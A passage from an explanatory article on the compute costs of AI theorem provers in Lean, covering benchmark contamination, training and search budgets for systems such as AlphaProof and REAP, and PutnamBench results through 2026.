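Majority voting can be used on any problem with a short answer, but it can reward mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. With enough samples, the wrong answer almost always wins the vote, and training then makes it even more common. The method is therefore least reliable on problems where success is rare.

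### Repeated training on benchmark problems

A model that repeatedly attempts benchmark problems during ordinary training may already be learning at test time. Rute raised this possibility about DeepSeek-Prover, an earlier model in the DeepSeek series. Its developers had collected competition problems from the internet, and he thought these might include all of miniF2F. If so, the model's score would partly measure what it learned from repeatedly trying to prove the test problems during training. Rute acknowledged that this might be too cynical and that someone would have to check the details.

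The reported budget leaves out the attempts a model makes at test problems during training. If a model makes 16 attempts at every test problem in each of 20 training rounds, it has made 320 attempts at each problem before the test begins. Its pass@32 score is therefore not comparable to that of a model that has never tried the problems. The earlier attempts do not reveal any proofs to the model, since it still has to find each proof itself and Lean still has to accept it.

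HyperTree Proof Search is another example. It openly trained on the Metamath validation theorems, which was in effect test-time training on many targets without generated variants.

To avoid this overlap in AlphaProof's main training, Hubert and colleagues removed documents that were too similar to the benchmark problems before translating the rest into Lean. The search-only results therefore measure performance on problems outside the reinforcement learning data. AlphaProof trains on the benchmark problems only at test time, and the reported compute budget includes this training.

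## What each method costs in compute

Researchers usually measure a prover's compute in accelerator time. An A100-day is one day on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, and a TPU-day is one day on a Google TPU chip. Training compute ranges from 60 A100-days for a small open prover to about 180,000 TPU-days for AlphaProof. The table keeps each developer's own units.

| System | Training | Proving |
|---|---|---|
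| GPT-f (2022 version) | about 2,000 A100-days | 0.1 A100-hours per search |
| HyperTree Proof Search, one-day run in Lean | 230 A100-days | 64 searches per problem, chip time not stated |
| HyperTree Proof Search, seven-day run in Lean | 1,620 A100-days | 64 searches per problem, chip time not stated |
| AlphaProof | about 100,000 TPU-days of auto-formalization, 80,000 of reinforcement learning and 10 of imitation | 2 TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days per problem |
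| REAP | 60 A100-days of reinforcement learning | 0.4 A100-hours and 10 core-hours per problem, for 32 searches |

Wang and colleagues evaluated REAP on the 244 problems of miniF2F using 32 A100s and 800 processor cores for about three hours. That is about 96 A100-hours and 2,400 core-hours in total, or roughly 0.4 A100-hours and 10 core-hours per problem. For other open provers, their comparison lists only the number of attempts, such as pass@32, and not the compute used per attempt or for training.

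GPT-f ran 64 searches on each miniF2F problem at 0.1 A100-hours per search, or 6.4 A100-hours per problem. That is 16 times the compute REAP used, yet GPT-f solved 36.6% of the test problems while REAP solved 79.9%. The two systems used different versions of Lean, but the gap is large enough to show that finding proofs of this difficulty now takes much less compute.

Proof searches use much of the training compute. Each round of Polu and colleagues' full experiment included about 33,200 searches. Each search took 0.1 A100-hours, so eight rounds took about 1,100 A100-days, more than half of the total. In HyperTree Proof Search's Lean runs, 200 of the 232 A100s ran searches and the other 32 trained the model.

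Auto-formalization, which wrote the formal statements, used more compute than any other part of AlphaProof. Averaged over 80 million statements, it took about 1.8 TPU-minutes per statement, compared with about 1.4 for the main reinforcement learning.

### Why the units do not convert

An A100 and a TPU differ in speed and memory, and their relative performance depends on the model, so converting A100-days to TPU-days by peak speed would be misleading. In step-by-step proving, the accelerator may also sit idle while Lean runs a tactic, and a chip that is idle for half the day still counts as a full chip-day.

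The budgets also cover different parts of the work. REAP's 60 A100-days cover only reinforcement learning. Its model began as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open language model, and was then trained on collections that include data from the earlier DeepSeek-Prover-V1. Other groups had already used compute to train that base model and produce much of that data. AlphaProof's total also excludes pre-training, in which one half of the network processed about 12 trillion tokens and the other half about 3 trillion.

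Cost per problem also depends on which problems are counted. Suppose a prover spends $10 on each of 100 problems and solves 20 of them. The cost is $10 per problem attempted but $50 per problem solved. A developer who counts only the money spent on the 20 successes would report $10 per solved problem. Hubert and colleagues divide AlphaProof's total TPU time by the number of problems in the benchmark, including those it didn't solve.

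### Returns on extra search and training

In AlphaProof's results, the compute needed for each additional solution rises quickly. On formal-imo, a set of 258 past olympiad problems, moving from 12 TPU-hours of search to 50 TPU-days of test-time training added 49.5 TPU-days per problem, or about 12,800 in total. AlphaProof solved about 26 more problems as a result, or one for every 485 TPU-days added. The table gives the same calculation for the other steps and for PutnamBench-test.

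| Increase in budget per problem | formal-imo: points gained | formal-imo: TPU-days per extra solution | PutnamBench-test: points gained | PutnamBench-test: TPU-days per extra solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours of search (× 360) | 10.5 | 4.7 | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| 12 TPU-hours of search to 50 TPU-days of training (× 100) | 10.2 | 485 | 6.1 | 811 |
| 50 to 500 TPU-days of training (× 10) | 4.4 | 10,200 | 10.6 | 4,250 |

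By comparison, the initial two-minute searches cost about six TPU-minutes per solved problem on formal-imo and seven on PutnamBench-test.

On formal-imo, the three tenfold increases in compute brought gains of 4.1, 5.1 and 4.4 percentage points. These gains were nearly constant, but each increase required ten times as much additional compute as the one before. Gains on PutnamBench-test varied more, at 4.5, 3.1 and 10.6 points. The largest gain there came right after the smallest, so a small gain at one budget doesn't prove that the method has reached its limit.

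The compute used per problem varies widely around these averages. During test-time training, AlphaProof stops working on a problem once it has proved it, so unsolved problems use more compute than average.

The benefit of extra compute also depends on the subject. Hubert and colleagues report that longer search raised the share of solved number theory problems on formal-imo from 38.6% to 61.3%, but added only 2.3 points in combinatorics. Algebra gained 8.3 points from longer search and 14.8 from the first 50 TPU-days of training. With a fixed amount of compute, a user would do better to run a longer search on a number theory problem before trying test-time training.

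HyperTree Proof Search shows similarly diminishing returns on ordinary training. Lample and colleagues report that their model solved 35.3% of the miniF2F test problems after supervised training, which took 50 A100-days. One day of online training, at 230 A100-days, raised this to 38.9%, and a full week, at 1,620 A100-days, raised it to 40.6%.

### Paying for training or for each problem

Training is a one-time cost, while search and test-time training cost more with every new problem. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning run used as much TPU time as any one of these:

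| Use of 80,000 TPU-days | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days each | 160 |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days each | 1,600 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours each | 160,000 |
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes each | 57.6 million |

If each problem gets only a two-minute search, training accounts for most of the total compute until the number of problems reaches tens of millions. If each problem gets 500 TPU-days of test-time training, the main training run accounts for less than half of the total after 160 problems. That threshold rises to 360 problems if auto-formalization is counted as part of training.

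Training changes what a search can achieve, so training compute and search compute are not interchangeable. AlphaProof's final network did better with short searches than earlier versions did with far longer ones. Test-time training also starts from this network, so the compute it needs per problem depends on the earlier training.

Hubert and colleagues give no prices. The estimates below are rough and based on a price of $2 per TPU-hour, a round number chosen for illustration. One problem would cost 7 cents for two minutes of search, $24 for 12 TPU-hours, $2,400 for 50 TPU-days and $24,000 for 500 TPU-days. The main training run would cost about $3.8 million and auto-formalization $4.8 million. All of these estimates are proportional to the hourly price.

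Polu and colleagues found that larger models consistently had a higher pass@1 but needed much more compute to sample from. With a fixed amount of compute, more attempts from a smaller model often gave better results. For example, suppose a small model proves a statement with probability 1% per attempt, and a larger one with probability 3% using four times the compute. With enough compute for 64 attempts, the small model has a 47% chance of finding at least one proof. The larger model gets 16 attempts from the same compute and has a 39% chance.

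### The checker's own cost

Lean runs on CPUs, so budgets given in A100-days or TPU-days leave out Lean's compute time. In HyperTree Proof Search's Lean runs, each of the 200 search machines used 48 CPU cores, for a total of 9,600. Over seven days, that is 67,200 core-days, in addition to the 1,620 A100-days. Lample and colleagues ran most of their comparisons in Metamath and their own Equations environment because Lean needed so much CPU time.

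REAP's evaluation used 25 CPU cores per A100. If renting one core costs a fiftieth as much as renting an A100, the cores running Lean add 50% to REAP's accelerator bill and nearly double the cost of each search machine in HyperTree Proof Search. AlphaProof's published budgets include only TPU time, so its full cost per problem is higher by an unknown amount.

A single tactic can use an enormous amount of processor time. For example, a tactic that tries to write out 2 to the power of one trillion would have to produce about 300 billion digits. Hubert and colleagues modified Lean to prevent this kind of waste:

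- They capped the size of the numbers that Lean can handle.
- They added a limit on elapsed time to Lean's own limit on computational steps, and made Lean check its use of resources more often.
- They compiled frequently used tactics, such as `linarith`, to C code, which made some of them six times faster.

Time limits can also reject valid proofs. Under a limit on elapsed time, a tactic that succeeds on an idle computer may fail on a busy one. In Milikic and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, more than half of the timed-out proofs were valid. A stricter limit reduces the compute used per attempt but may require more attempts.

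Saving proof states also avoids a lot of computation. If Lean has to replay a proof from the beginning each time a search adds a tactic, reaching step 20 takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 tactic executions, compared with 20 if every state is saved. AlphaProof and REAP both save states so that the search can return to them directly. Saving states avoids even more computation in a tree, where many branches share the same opening steps.

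A prover can also learn to use less processor time in Lean. HyperTree Proof Search normally learns from the shortest proof of each theorem, but for Lean, Lample and colleagues trained it on the proof that took the least processor time. After three days, this version had proved 50.4% of the miniF2F validation problems during training, compared with 47.5% when they chose proofs by depth. The share of tactics that timed out fell by 40%.

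The model also chose different tactics. It used `simp`, Lean's general simplifier, about 40% less often and the faster `rewrite` tactic more than three times as often. Its use of `linarith` stayed the same, so the speedup did not come from avoiding all automation. The result supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion to include execution time in REAP's objective, because REAP's later training produced shorter proofs made of slower tactics.

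### PutnamBench in late 2026

In July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024) announced PutnamBench in a Lean community chat and reported that the methods tested had solved only one of its 640 Lean problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) claims that the company's prover had solved all 672 problems in the benchmark's current version by August 25, 2026, at an average cost of about $74 each. The average proof took about six hours and used 18 lemmas.

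Logical Intelligence's earlier figures show that Aleph's cost grew as it solved more of the benchmark. The first report, *Aleph prover* (2025), came out when the previous leader had solved 462 problems.

| Date | Problems solved | Average cost per solved problem | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2025 | 500 of 660 | $23 | not stated |
| December 22, 2025 | 637 of 672 | $54 | $377 |
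| January 6, 2026 | 668 of 672 | $68 | $1,012 |
| August 25, 2026 | 672 of 672 | $74 | $1,469 |

If each average covers all the problems solved by that date, the added problems cost far more than the averages. The 137 added in Logical Intelligence's December report would have cost about $170 each, and the 31 added in its January report about $360 each. Based on the August figures, the last four would have cost roughly $1,100 each, nearly fifty times the average for the first 500. However, the August figures may come from a fresh run on the whole benchmark, in which case this last estimate doesn't apply.

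These are all the company's own figures, and it is unclear whether they include development or failed runs. Even so, AlphaProof's longest runs were evidently much more expensive. At 500 TPU-days per problem, AlphaProof solved 56.1% of PutnamBench-test, using about 21,400 TPU-hours per solution. This would match Aleph's $74 only if a TPU-hour cost about a third of a cent. AlphaProof's searches of 12 TPU-hours per problem cost about $61 per solution at the assumed price of $2 per TPU-hour, but they solved only 39.4% of the problems.

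Small open provers are still far behind on this benchmark. REAP solved 21 of 660 problems with 32 searches per problem. The best open model described earlier, the version of Goedel-Prover-V2 trained to repair its own proofs, solved 110 with 256 proofs per problem.

General-purpose models can do better than that without being trained as provers. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (2025) describes tests of general coding agents that write Lean proofs. The best setup solved 213 PutnamBench problems, which would have earned third place on the leaderboard in December 2025. That was about twice as many as the repair-trained open model solved, but less than half of Aleph's total at the time.

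The available results show that general coding agents can beat some specialized provers, but not that they do so for less money. G-Research calls the tests "somewhat slow and expensive", which is too vague to compare with Aleph's dollar figures or the open model's 256 attempts. Finding out would require tests with equal spending limits, like those on Erdős problems in the previous section.

Published budgets can also omit human help. Numina-Lean-Agent, another system for proving theorems in Lean, used different budgets for different problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, and a special method for problem A5. In another Lean community chat, Myers (2026) asked whether the AI had made these choices, or whether people had made them before or after seeing its attempts. If people raise the budget after a failed run, they supply information about which problems need more work, and the compute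 used in the successful run alone understates the total.

Aleph has reportedly solved every problem in PutnamBench, so the benchmark can now distinguish the leading systems only by cost. Another leaderboard, on the Lean website, ranks outside participants by how many of a set of hard formalization problems they have solved, regardless of how much they spend on each proof. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover led it in early September 2026 with 264 solved problems.
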